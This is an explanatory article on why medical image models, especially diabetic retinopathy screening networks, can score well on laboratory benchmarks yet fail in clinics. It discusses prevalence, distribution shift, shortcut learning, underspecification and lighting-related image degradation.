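# Why medical deep-learning models that pass laboratory tests can fail in real clinics

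## What medical image models do and how they are scored

A deep-learning model for medical images is a many-layered neural network, a large mathematical function that turns the pixels of a picture into a number, such as the probability of a disease. Researchers have built these models for X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides and pictures of the eye, and since the mid-2010s many have matched specialists on collections of test images. In daily clinical use, some have done about as well as in the laboratory, while others have made more errors or rejected a large share of the pictures that staff took.

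Screening for diabetic eye disease shows both outcomes, and researchers have studied it at most steps from the benchmark to the clinic. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It affects about 30% of people with diabetes and can cause blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early. Most countries have too few eye doctors to find it early. According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, 589 million adults have diabetes and there are about 233,000 ophthalmologists. Most of these ophthalmologists practise in high-income countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live elsewhere.

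### From photograph to referral

Screening starts with a fundus photograph, a picture of the back of the eye that a nurse or technician takes through the pupil. A trained reader looks for small bleeds, bulging vessels and fatty deposits, and grades the retinopathy as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow). Screening reduces these five grades to whether the patient needs closer attention than a yearly photograph. The usual threshold is moderate retinopathy, because guidelines recommend closer follow-up from that stage. Doctors call retinopathy at or above this threshold, or signs of macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), *referable* disease.

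A model does the reader's part of this job in two steps. The network turns the photograph into a severity score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into "refer" or "do not refer". A patient whose photograph scores 0.4 is referred to a specialist if the threshold is 0.3, but not if it is 0.5. The developers choose the threshold. Lowering it reduces missed disease but increases needless referrals.

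The network learns to score photographs through training. Its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it computes, start out at random values or at values learned on an unrelated task. The training program feeds in a photograph that ophthalmologists have already graded, compares the network's output with their grade, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The network receives only pictures and grades, with no description of a haemorrhage, so it can learn any pattern of pixels that helps predict the grade, including patterns that have nothing to do with the disease.

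A model can do very well on its training photographs just because it has learned their peculiarities, so developers test it on others. How much this shows depends on where the other photographs come from. A *held-out test set* consists of images that the developers kept out of training. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, advises in its glossary of AI terms that test data should be independent of the data used for training and for tuning, the stage at which developers compare versions of a model and adjust its settings. (Machine-learning papers sometimes call tuning "validation", which can be confusing.) *External validation* uses images from places that supplied no training data, so the cameras, staff and patients may all differ. Both kinds of test usually use stored images. In a *prospective study*, researchers set the rules first and then run the model on patients as they arrive,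 using whatever photographs the staff can take that day.

### The 2016 laboratory result

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, reported the best-known laboratory result on this task. The team, most of them at Google, collected 128,175 fundus photographs from EyePACS, a US screening network, and from three eye hospitals in India. Each photograph received three to seven grades from a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. The team used 80% of the photographs to fit the weights and 20% for tuning. The final score was the average over ten networks, each with 22 million parameters.

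The model's two test sets were EyePACS-1 and Messidor-2. EyePACS-1 holds 9,963 photographs from 4,997 patients at sites in the EyePACS screening network. None of these photographs had appeared in training, but the same network had supplied training images, so EyePACS-1 is a held-out test, not strictly external validation. Messidor-2 holds 1,748 photographs from 874 patients at three French hospitals. No French hospital had supplied training images, so this was external validation, though on a small set from a single camera model.

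Models are scored against a *reference standard*, the diagnosis that counts as correct. Here it was the majority vote of eight ophthalmologists for the US photographs and seven for the French ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it clears, where "healthy" means free of referable disease. The US set contained 683 photographs with referable disease among the 8,788 that the panel could read. At a threshold chosen to match the specificity of human graders, the model flagged 617 of the 683 (90.3%) and cleared 7,955 of the other 8,105 (98.1%). The team also tried a threshold for screening, where missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm. Sensitivity rose to 97.5% and specificity fell to 93.4%, so the model flagged about 50 more photographs with referable disease but also raised about 385 more false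 alarms.

| Test set | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 (US) | High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1 (US) | High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 (France) | High specificity | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 (France) | High sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% |

Since every threshold gives a different pair of figures, researchers also report a single number for all thresholds. They vary the threshold across its whole range, plot sensitivity against the share of healthy cases that the model wrongly flags, and measure the area under the curve. This area, the *AUROC*, equals the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Gulshan and colleagues obtained 0.991 on the US set and 0.990 on the French set. However, a clinic works at one threshold, and the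 AUROC only measures whether the scores are in the right order. If a new camera lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but the model would miss patients whose scores fell below the threshold.

All these figures measure agreement with a panel whose members often disagreed with each other. The eight members were unanimous on only 19.6% of the referable photographs in the US set, compared with 85.6% of the rest. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged that their model may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss.

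The score also applies only to one particular set of weights, and other teams that follow the same method may not get the same score. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, trained the same network design on a public collection of EyePACS images with a single grade per picture. Their AUROC was 0.951 on US images but only 0.853 on Messidor-2. They did not think this overturned the original finding, because their data and grades differed from the original study's in several ways. When they asked the Google team about the gap between the two test sets, the team thought the most likely reason was that training on one collection had fitted the network too closely to that collection's cameras and patients.

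### Photographs too poor to read

An *ungradable image* is one that a person or the model's own quality check rates as too poor to support a diagnosis, for example because it is out of focus, too dark or too bright. The panel could not fully grade 1,158 of the US photographs, about 12%, and Gulshan and colleagues excluded them from the main result. They also ran an analysis that treated every ungradable image as a referral, which is closer to what happens in a clinic, where somebody still has to examine the patient. At the screening threshold, sensitivity was then 96.7%. Specificity was 84.0%, meaning the false-alarm rate rose from 6.6% to 16%.

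Messidor-2 could not be used for that analysis because only three of its 1,748 pictures were ungradable. In the collection that supplied the training images, about a quarter of the pictures that graders checked for quality were not fully gradable. A near-perfect score on Messidor-2 is therefore no evidence of how well a model performs on bad photographs.

The problem persisted outside the laboratory. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) audited the screening system developed from the 2016 work, after it had screened about 600,000 patients. In a random sample of 4,537 photographs, human graders found 13.1% ungradable for retinopathy, while the model's quality check rejected 20.9%. Part of that difference was deliberate, because the developers had set the check to pass only better pictures to the network that grades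 disease.

### How the same model gives two clinics different results

A patient who has just received a referral will want to know how likely it is that they really have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity don't answer this. The figure they need is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Its counterpart, the *negative predictive value*, is the share of cleared patients who are free of it. Both depend on how common the disease is among the people who come to be screened:

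positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This example assumes, generously, that the 2016 model at its screening threshold has 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity in every clinic. If a hospital clinic screens 10,000 people, 10% of whom have referable disease, the model flags 975 of the 1,000 people with the disease and 594 of the 9,000 without it. Of the 1,569 people flagged, 62% have the disease (the positive predictive value). If a village programme screens 10,000 people, 2% of whom have referable disease, the model flags 195 of the 200 people with the disease and about 647 of the 9,800 without it, so the positive predictive value is 23%.

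The model is the same in the village as in the hospital. But the specialist who receives the village's referrals sees more than three healthy patients for every diseased one, and could easily conclude that the published accuracy was wrong.

The Indian audit shows the same arithmetic in practice. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, Brant and colleagues measured 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity, but because the prevalence was only 3.7%, the positive predictive value was 50.7%. About half of the flagged patients therefore did not have advanced disease. A flagged patient was still about 14 times as likely to have it as the average patient, and the developers had set the threshold to favour sensitivity. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many specialists are available to examine the patients flagged in error. A low positive predictive value is therefore weak evidence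 that a model has failed, unless one also knows the prevalence.

### What makes a model fixed

Both imaginary clinics used an identical model, and manufacturers normally sell models this way. Regulators usually call such a model "locked", which the FDA defines as giving the same output each time for the same input and not changing with use. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on the oversight of medical AI after it reaches the market, devices with machine learning are generally locked once regulators have authorised them, and the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 by June 2026. Manufacturers can still issue updates. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company may describe future changes and its methods for testing them in advance, then make those changes without a new application for each. According to RAPS's *Study finds low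 PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, researchers found such plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025.

A fixed model is inflexible in a fairly narrow sense. Its weights don't change after training, and its threshold stays where the developers set it, whoever the patient is. Its software also needs input in a certain form. The 2016 test photographs showed a 45-degree view of the retina. Voets and colleagues describe a preparatory step that located the round disc of the retina in each picture and scaled it to 299 by 299 pixels. The software failed to find the disc in 17 of the US photographs, and the team dropped them.

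A model gives the same image the same grade every time, which Gulshan and colleagues counted as an advantage. This consistency is useful because human graders don't always repeat their own grades. But it applies only to identical images, and a clinic never takes exactly the same picture twice. A different lamp or camera changes the pixels, and the model may then give the same eye a different score.

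When a fundus photograph comes out dark, the nurse who took it knows that the room lamp has probably narrowed the patient's pupil, so too little of the camera's flash got through. The nurse switches off the lamp, waits for the pupil to widen and takes another picture. The model has only the pixels of the dark photograph. It can score the image, or its quality check can reject it, and it will treat the next equally dark picture the same way. Clinic staff in Thailand later encountered this problem with real patients.

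### Between a benchmark score and a patient's sight

In a post that accompanied the 2016 paper, Peng and Gulshan (2016), in *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*, cautioned that reading the photograph is only one part of the process that leads to a diagnosis. A screening programme can lose patients, or accuracy, at each of these stages:

1. The patient attends. In the United States, according to the review in Retinal Physician, fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes keep to the recommended eye screening.
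2. Staff take a photograph, with the room, camera and minutes they have.
3. The quality check accepts the photograph or rejects it.
4. The network scores it, using weights that came from other cameras and other patients.
5. The threshold turns the score into a decision, which may suit one clinic's prevalence and swamp another clinic's specialists.
6. The patient hears the result and travels to a specialist.
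7. The specialist confirms the disease and treats it in time. The standard criteria for screening programmes, which Wilson and Jungner drew up, ask for these facilities to be in place before screening begins.

The benchmark covers only stages 4 and 5, and usually only readable pictures. Losses at the other stages compound the model's misses. Suppose the quality check rejects 20.9% of photographs, as in the Indian audit, and disease is equally common among patients with rejected and accepted photographs. If a clinic sent the patients with rejected photographs home, a model with 97.5% sensitivity on readable photographs would find about 77% of the people with disease. If three in ten of the people it found never reached a specialist, only about 54% of those with disease would see one. The Indian programme avoided the loss at the quality check by referring every patient with an ungradable image,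 which gave the hospitals more patients to examine.

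## Why a fixed model can pass its test and fail at a new site

A good benchmark result at one hospital may not hold at another. A held-out test estimates how often a model errs on images from the source that supplied the test, and a new clinic is a different source.

### What a held-out test estimates

Call an image X and its correct label Y, for instance a fundus photograph and the panel's verdict on whether it shows referable disease. Every pair of image and label has some probability of turning up at the hospitals that supplied the training data. All those probabilities together are the training distribution, P(X,Y). The clinic that later uses the model has its own distribution, Q(X,Y). Let L be 1 when a model f gives the wrong answer and 0 when it gives the right one. The expected error in each place is then

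R_P(f) = Σ P(x,y) × L(f(x), y)

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x,y) × L(f(x), y)

where each sum runs over all possible pairs. A fixed model makes the same errors on the same images in both lines. Only the frequency of those images differs.

Developers can't compute R_P exactly, but they can estimate it by averaging L over a held-out sample, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. For example, the US test of the 2016 retinal model gives its sensitivity on photographs of that kind to within about two percentage points. Ten times as many photographs would cut the uncertainty to under one point. But they would all come from P, so no matter how many there were, they would give no direct information about a clinic with a different camera.

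To see how wide the gap can be, suppose P contains no dark photographs. Take any model f, and build a second model g that gives the same answer as f on every well-lit photograph and the opposite answer on every dark one. The two models get identical scores on every held-out test, however large. Now suppose that a fifth of a clinic's photographs are dark and the rest look like the training data. The error there is

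R_Q = 0.8 × R_P + 0.2 × (error on dark photographs)

If R_P is 5%, the clinic's error could be anything from 4% to 24%. The held-out test settles only the first term.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) note in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that test-set performance often doesn't represent clinical performance, though developers often assume it does. They add that performance at the new site can be "arbitrarily poor" if nothing is known about how P and Q differ. A clinic can't easily check the model's performance there, because its images arrive without a reference standard.

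The two distributions can differ even within one hospital, so a model's home clinic can act as a new site. When researchers drop poor images from a dataset, as Gulshan and colleagues did for their main result, the effect resembles a change of camera, because the test then contains only pictures of a quality that the clinic can't always produce.

### How clinics differ, and what a new threshold can fix

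*Distribution shift* is a difference between P and Q. In the published version of *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro and colleagues classify shifts by what has changed between the patient's body and the label. The type of shift matters because moving the threshold, the easiest repair for a fixed model, works for only some of them.

| Shift | What changes | Medical case | Does a new threshold help? |
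|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How the same anatomy becomes pixels | A hospital replaces its mammography scanner | Yes, if the scores stay in the right order |
| Patient population | Which bodies staff photograph | A kidney model meets younger infants | Not if the training data lacked such patients |
| Disease frequency | The share of patients who are ill | A hospital model moves to a village programme | Yes |
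| Labelling | What the graders call diseased | Two centres use different grading scales | Only if they place the line differently on the same scale |

The simplest difference between sites is how common the disease is. If nothing else changes, diseased and healthy eyes each look the same as before, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but a given score corresponds to a different chance of disease. Suppose a model's scores are accurate probabilities at a hospital where 10% of patients have referable disease. Converting a score for a village where 2% have it means multiplying the odds by (2/98) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.18. A score of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disease at the hospital, therefore means a 16% chance in the village. If the village wants to refer only people who are more likely than not to have the disease, it needs a threshold of about 0.84 on the original score. The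 only new figure needed for this adjustment is the local prevalence, and the model does not have to be retrained.

Acquisition shift is harder. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) studied it in breast cancer screening. They trained a network to detect cancer and set its threshold on images from one maker's scanner so that sensitivity equalled specificity. They then ran the network on images from three other makers' scanners. The AUROC stayed about as high on all three, so the network still ranked cancers above healthy breasts, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity at the old threshold changed substantially.

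The correction rescales the new scanner's scores until they have the same distribution as the old scanner's. If 5% of the old scores were above the threshold, 5% of the new ones will be too. This amounts to choosing a new threshold, and it doesn't require diagnoses for the new cases. About 250 cases from the new scanner were enough. On a scanner in Hungary, the correction raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test) from 0.295 to 0.651. On the two British scanners, the index stayed at about 0.60 and 0.64. The correction restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity there too, but one rose about as much as the other fell.

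Changing the threshold does not change how the model ranks the eyes. If the new camera blurs small bleeds so that diseased eyes score no higher than healthy ones, no threshold will separate the two groups well.

Castro and colleagues expect a model to remain valid for new patients if its labels come from looking at the image, as retinal grades do, and its training data covered those patients' range of anatomy. If the data didn't cover that range, changing the threshold can't make up for the missing examples. They also describe a related shift in which the disease itself looks different. For instance, most "referable" retinopathy might be advanced at a referral hospital but moderate in a screening van, where the same model would miss more cases because the signs are fainter. They conclude that nobody can correct this kind of shift without strong assumptions about how the appearance has changed.

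Labelling shift can occur even when the patients and images stay the same. One centre may use senior radiologists and another trainees, or two centres may follow slightly different grading rules. If one centre refers patients from mild retinopathy and the other from moderate, lowering the model's threshold may roughly match it to the first centre's rule. But if the graders disagree about which signs matter, someone has to relabel images.

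A new site usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin photographs from US clinics with photographs from Australia and New Zealand, where the equipment, patients, disease frequencies and seasons were all different. *The silent trial* describes a model meant to detect obstruction in images of children's kidneys. The model did much worse in a silent trial, in which it ran on current patients without influencing their care. These patients were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, against 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after identical processing. The researchers thought these differences might explain the drop, but the comparison couldn't show how much each had contributed.

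Simple corrections are also risky when both the images and the disease frequency change. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), simple recalibration for a new disease frequency assumes that the images haven't changed, while corrections for a new scanner fail if the disease frequency has changed. The two changes can look alike in a model's scores. If the share of patients with high scores rises from 10% to 15%, the clinic should refer the extra patients if more people are ill, but raise the threshold if a new scanner has raised everyone's score.

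### Shortcuts

In the cases so far, the model has learned real signs of disease, but those signs look different at the new site. A model may also have learned a *shortcut*, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

In an invented example, a group of hospitals has 1,000 training images, half from patients with a disease and half from healthy people. The disease causes a lesion, and a network can detect its presence or absence with 85% accuracy in both groups. One scanner prints a small mark in the corner of its images. Staff send most suspected cases to that scanner, so the mark appears in 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones.

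A network that uses only the mark classifies 900 images correctly, compared with 850 for a network that uses the lesion. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so it pushes the network towards using the mark. A held-out test doesn't reveal the problem, because the held-out images come from the same scanners and the mark gives the right answer on about 90% of them too. Developers who compared the two networks on this test would release the one that doesn't use the lesion.

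Suppose a clinic uses the model with the scanner that prints the mark. Every image has the mark, so the model flags every patient, which gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. At a clinic whose scanner prints no mark, the model flags nobody, so sensitivity is 0% and specificity is 100%. If 10% of that second clinic's patients had the disease, the model would classify 90% of all its patients correctly while missing every case. The network that relies on the lesion would have kept its 85% at both clinics.

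A real network would probably use both cues. If the cues err independently, the best estimate of the chance of disease is 98% with both, 61% with only the mark, 39% with only the lesion and 2% with neither. At a threshold of 50%, this network flags every patient with the mark and no one else, so it too flags everyone at the first clinic. But it still gives patients there with a visible lesion a higher score (98%) than those without (61%), so raising the threshold to 80% would restore 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The network that learned only the mark gives everyone at that clinic the same score, so no threshold can separate patients with the disease from those without it. Two models with the same held-out accuracy and the same failure may therefore differ in whether they can be repaired without retraining.

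Printed marks are a realistic example, since *RadEdit* (2023) lists image markings among the features that vary with the scanner. Real networks have learned similar cues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion network that relied strongly on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The surgeons may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the most accurate model for those data would have to use the ink. But the model is meant to help with that judgement, so in use, nobody will have drawn the ink yet. Zech and colleagues found that networks could recognise which hospital had produced a chest X-ray, which helps predict the diagnosis when one hospital treats sicker patients.

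Shortcuts can also arise from two seemingly harmless differences in data collection. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer study that scans mostly younger men on a high-resolution research scanner. If the clinic has older men and a weaker scanner, a model trained on images from both the study and the clinic may learn to use image quality to predict cancer risk.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in the clinic

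In the invented example, the network learned to use the mark because it was more accurate than the lesion. If both were instead right 85% of the time, training would favor neither, and which one the network used might depend on the random numbers with which training began. One run could produce a network that uses the lesion and another a network that uses the mark, with the same score on the held-out test.

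D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from the surgical ink case, where using the wrong feature improves a model's score on the data, so every well-trained model should show the same defect. An underspecified procedure could have produced a good model, but that model's held-out score would be no better than the others'.

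They train a model several times, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training). They confirm that the copies score about the same on the ordinary test, then compare them on stress tests. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard network on everyday photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Strong changes in brightness lowered the average to 60.7%, but the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The damage from pixelation therefore depended much more on the seed than the damage from brightness changes did.

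The retinal experiment used a network much like the 2016 model, trained on photographs from EyePACS and Indian eye hospitals. The team made ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. They tested the copies on 3,712 photographs from familiar types of camera and 287 from a type absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between copies on the unfamiliar type. A smaller test set produces more variation by itself, but the team found that sample size probably didn't explain the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). They also compared how well two copies' scores matched the real frequency of disease, and found almost no difference on each of the four familiar types but a clear difference on the fifth. At a fixed threshold, a clinic with the fifth type of camera could get different referrals depending on which copy it used.

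The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The team trained ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions and measured accuracy separately for patients grouped by the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its colour and response to sunlight. They tested whether accuracy within each group varied more between copies than chance would explain.

| Skin type | Photographs | p-value |
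|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, but four independent tests would produce at least one value this low by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. The type V group was too small to support a conclusion.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes both networks as research precursors validated only on randomly held-out data, so neither experiment shows that a product on the market has this problem. The paper recommends external validation as part of the solution, but an external test applies only to the particular weights tested. If a manufacturer retrains a model for an update and checks only that the held-out score hasn't dropped, the new version could behave differently on some clinic's camera.

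### Errors from missing context

A model may also fail because its input lacks something that a clinician would know. In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) call the result a *contextual error*, an output that looks reasonable given the record but is wrong because context is missing or misunderstood. The paper, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, is about foundation models. Developers train these large models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks, including reading images.

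One of their cases is a patient who comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms and has never acted on a referral to a cancer specialist. Reminding the patient to book the appointment, the obvious advice, is useless if they live far from the clinic, have no transport or can't take time off work, and the record may not show any of these obstacles. Another is a risk score for use in several countries, which can give misleading results if it ignores local differences in disease frequency and care.

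Li and colleagues name two common causes of such errors. One is distribution shift between places. The other is that developers train many models on general medical literature, examination-style questions or narrow tasks, which leave out much of what matters in real care. Retraining a model for every specialty, region and clinic would take too much data and work, so they propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the situation while in use, without changing its weights.

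The argument fits the formal account above. Let C stand for some fact about the setting, such as the local frequency of a disease. What a model learns about the label from the image is an average over the values of C in the training hospitals:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,c) × P(c|X)

If C takes other values at the clinic, this average is wrong there, even if the model learned it perfectly. Giving the model C as an input would solve the problem if the training data contained enough cases of each kind.

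Li and colleagues propose this as a research programme and report no experiment. Evidence from other work is mixed. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the records of patients admitted on weekdays, then tested them on weekend admissions, when staff order tests in a different pattern. A network that also modelled when staff ordered laboratory tests and which of 21 tests they chose was more robust to this change than models that ignored this information. This supports giving models context, but the records came from a single database. In the kidney study, by contrast, adding each patient's age and the side of the affected kidney to the model's inputs improved the AUROC slightly and left the other measures unchanged.

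Context will probably help only sometimes, for two reasons. First, extra information can become a shortcut, as the surgeons' ink did. Second, the picture may not contain the information needed for a diagnosis. If too little light reached the retina, telling the model that the room was bright might explain why the photograph is dark, but it wouldn't reveal a haemorrhage that the camera failed to record.

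### What the theory cannot predict

These arguments show that a model with an excellent held-out score can fail at a new site, but they do not establish how often this happens or how much accuracy the model loses. In the example with the dark photographs, the held-out result was equally consistent with an error of 4% and an error of 24%.

Some shifts do little harm. In *covariate shift*, the mix of images changes but the relation between image and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), such shift is common in medical imaging because scanners, procedures and patients differ. A model that has learned the relation well stays accurate on the kinds of images that were common in training. Its average error may still rise if the clinic has a larger share of difficult images, or fall if it has a smaller one.

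A model can perform better at a new site than at its old one. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), a paper mainly about synthetic test images, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one of two groups of scanners and tested them on the other. They matched the groups by patient age and frequency of pneumonia, so neither could explain the outcome. Performance fell substantially when networks trained on one group were tested on the other, but rose when the groups were swapped.

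The type of shift alone is a poor predictor of how much a model's performance will drop. In the two retinal studies from the previous section, Gulshan and colleagues' model performed almost as well on French photographs as on US ones, but Voets and colleagues' model lost about a tenth of its AUROC after the same change.

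## Laboratory experiments on light and image quality

Researchers can estimate how much accuracy a model will lose in a badly lit room by taking images it reads well, degrading them in a controlled way and counting the extra errors. The reliability of the estimate depends on how closely the degraded images resemble images taken in poor light.

### How room light spoils a fundus photograph

According to *Impact of illumination spectrum and eye pigmentation on image quality*, most fundus cameras illuminate and photograph the retina through the pupil, and they need complicated optics to avoid reflections. Light from any source other than the camera's lamp makes reflections harder to avoid.

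Shen, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Enhancing Low-Quality Retinal Fundus Images*, describe how room light enters through the gap between the patient's eye and the camera and mixes with the camera's own light. This stray light reaches some parts of the picture more than others, so one side of the retina may look washed out while the rest looks normal. It also interferes with the automatic exposure, so the whole picture may come out too bright or too dark.

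A bright room also harms image quality by narrowing the pupil. Clinics that photograph patients without pupil-widening drops therefore darken the room first. In *Nonmydriatic Photographic Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Pregnant Patients with Pre-Existing Diabetes*, patients waited in the dark for one to two minutes to let their pupils widen naturally, and staff kept the lights off while taking the photographs. The camera needed a pupil at least 3.8 mm wide. *The German AugUR study*, which examines older people, allows five minutes in the dark and still offers drops, because pupils shrink with age. If the pupil stays too small, the picture can be too dark and blurred to grade, according to the practical guide *Taking good retinal images for DR screening*.

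When a pupil narrows from 4 mm to 3 mm, its area falls by 44%, to 56% of the original. Light passes through the pupil both entering and leaving the eye, so if it filled the whole opening each time, only about 32% as much would return to the camera. This is a rough guide, because real cameras use separate parts of the pupil for incoming and outgoing light.

*Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* gives an idea of how much pupil size matters in practice. Two doctors used a handheld camera to photograph 700 people with diabetes before and after drops that widen the pupil. Before the drops, 31.0% of patients had at least one eye that at least one doctor couldn't grade, compared with 11.4% after. The share with both eyes ungradable for both doctors fell from 12.0% to 1.1%. In *Development and Validation of a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Modality*, a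 protocol for a test of the same design, the camera needs a pupil of 3.5 mm and the drops widen it to 5 or 6 mm.

Some cameras work much better than others when pupils are small. *Feasibility and clinical utility of handheld fundus cameras for retinal imaging* compared five devices. Three always produced an image, with or without pupil-dilating drops. The other two each produced an image in 10% of attempts without drops. With drops, one succeeded in 60% of attempts and the other in 80%.

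### The Shen equation

Shen and colleagues turned their account of stray light into a formula that spoils a clean photograph on purpose:

x′ = clip(α(J·G + x) + β; s)

Here x is the clean photograph and x′ the spoiled one. Each pixel has a brightness, which in the example below runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the brightest value that the file can hold). The other symbols are these:

- J is a patch of extra or missing light. It has one value inside a circle, whose centre and radius the researcher chooses, and is zero elsewhere. A positive value imitates a leak of light and a negative value a shaded area.
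- G is a Gaussian kernel, a smoothing filter that makes the patch fade out gradually. The dot between J and G means "smooth J with G", not ordinary multiplication.
- α is the contrast factor, which multiplies every pixel.
- β is the brightness shift, which adds the same amount to every pixel.
- s sets the saturation level. The clip function replaces any value above that level with the level itself, as a camera does when too much light hits its sensor.

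Suppose a patch of healthy retina has a brightness of 0.50 and a small haemorrhage on it has 0.40. Stray light adds 0.30 to both, α is 1.2, and clipping starts at 1.

| Step | Healthy retina | Haemorrhage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Add the leak (0.30) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Multiply by α (1.2) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Add β = 0.1, then clip | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
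| Add β = 0.2 instead, then clip | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In this example, clipping removes the haemorrhage abruptly as β increases. Up to a β of 0.04, nothing is clipped and the haemorrhage is as easy to separate from its background as before. At 0.1, the healthy retina has reached the maximum pixel value, and the difference between it and the haemorrhage has halved. At 0.16 or more, including 0.2, the haemorrhage has also reached the maximum and is no longer visible.

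No later processing of that image can bring the lesion back. If nothing had clipped, software that knew the settings could subtract β, divide by α, subtract the leak and recover the original exactly. After clipping, the file holds 1.00 for both tissues, and it would hold the same value if the eye were healthy. A program can still paint something plausible over the white area, but it has to guess from the surrounding pixels or from other people's retinas. A better diagnostic model would face the same problem, so the patient needs another photograph. (A colour photograph stores three values for each pixel, for red, green and blue. A lesion disappears entirely only if all three clip.)

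Underexposure destroys information more gradually. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so the lesion in the clean image is about 26 levels darker than its background. If the picture receives a tenth of the light, the gap shrinks to about 3 levels, and random sensor noise can hide it. Brightening the picture afterwards widens the gap but also amplifies the noise.

Shen and colleagues wrote separate formulas for two other faults. One smooths the whole picture with a Gaussian filter and adds random noise, to imitate poor focus or a moving eye. The other adds soft-edged spots, to imitate dust on the lens. Both faults matter for retinopathy because many of its signs are round and only a few pixels wide, so blur can erase them and dust can be mistaken for them.

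They designed the formulas to produce training pairs for software that cleans up photographs. Other researchers have since used the formulas for testing. For example, *Comparing the Robustness of ResNet, Swin-Transformer, and MLP-Mixer under Unique Distribution Shifts* applies the light, blur and dust formulas separately, so that an increase in errors has only one possible cause.

### Colour and shadow on skin

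A fundus camera has its own lamp, but a phone photograph of a rash usually depends on the light in the room, so the colour the phone records depends on both the skin and the light. A warm lamp makes any skin look redder, and redness is also a sign of inflammation. A shadow across half of a mole can imitate asymmetry and the presence of several colours, two of the warning signs of melanoma in the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use.

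Phones use white balance to try to remove the colour of the light from a picture. One simple method, called grey-world, assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey, so it rescales the picture's red, green and blue channels until their averages match. This works on a varied scene but fails when one colour fills the frame (Nedaei, Tiensuu and colleagues, 2026, *TLNM*), as in a close-up of skin.

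If normal skin fills the frame, with red at 0.60, green at 0.45 and blue at 0.36, grey-world rescales every channel to their average, 0.47, which makes the picture grey. If inflamed skin fills the frame instead, at 0.75, 0.40 and 0.35, the picture becomes a grey of 0.50. The redness that distinguished the two pictures is lost, and only a slight difference in brightness remains. A phone's own software is more sophisticated, but it too has to estimate how much of the colour comes from the lighting. It also adjusts exposure, sharpens edges, reduces noise and compresses the file, and each make of phone does this differently.

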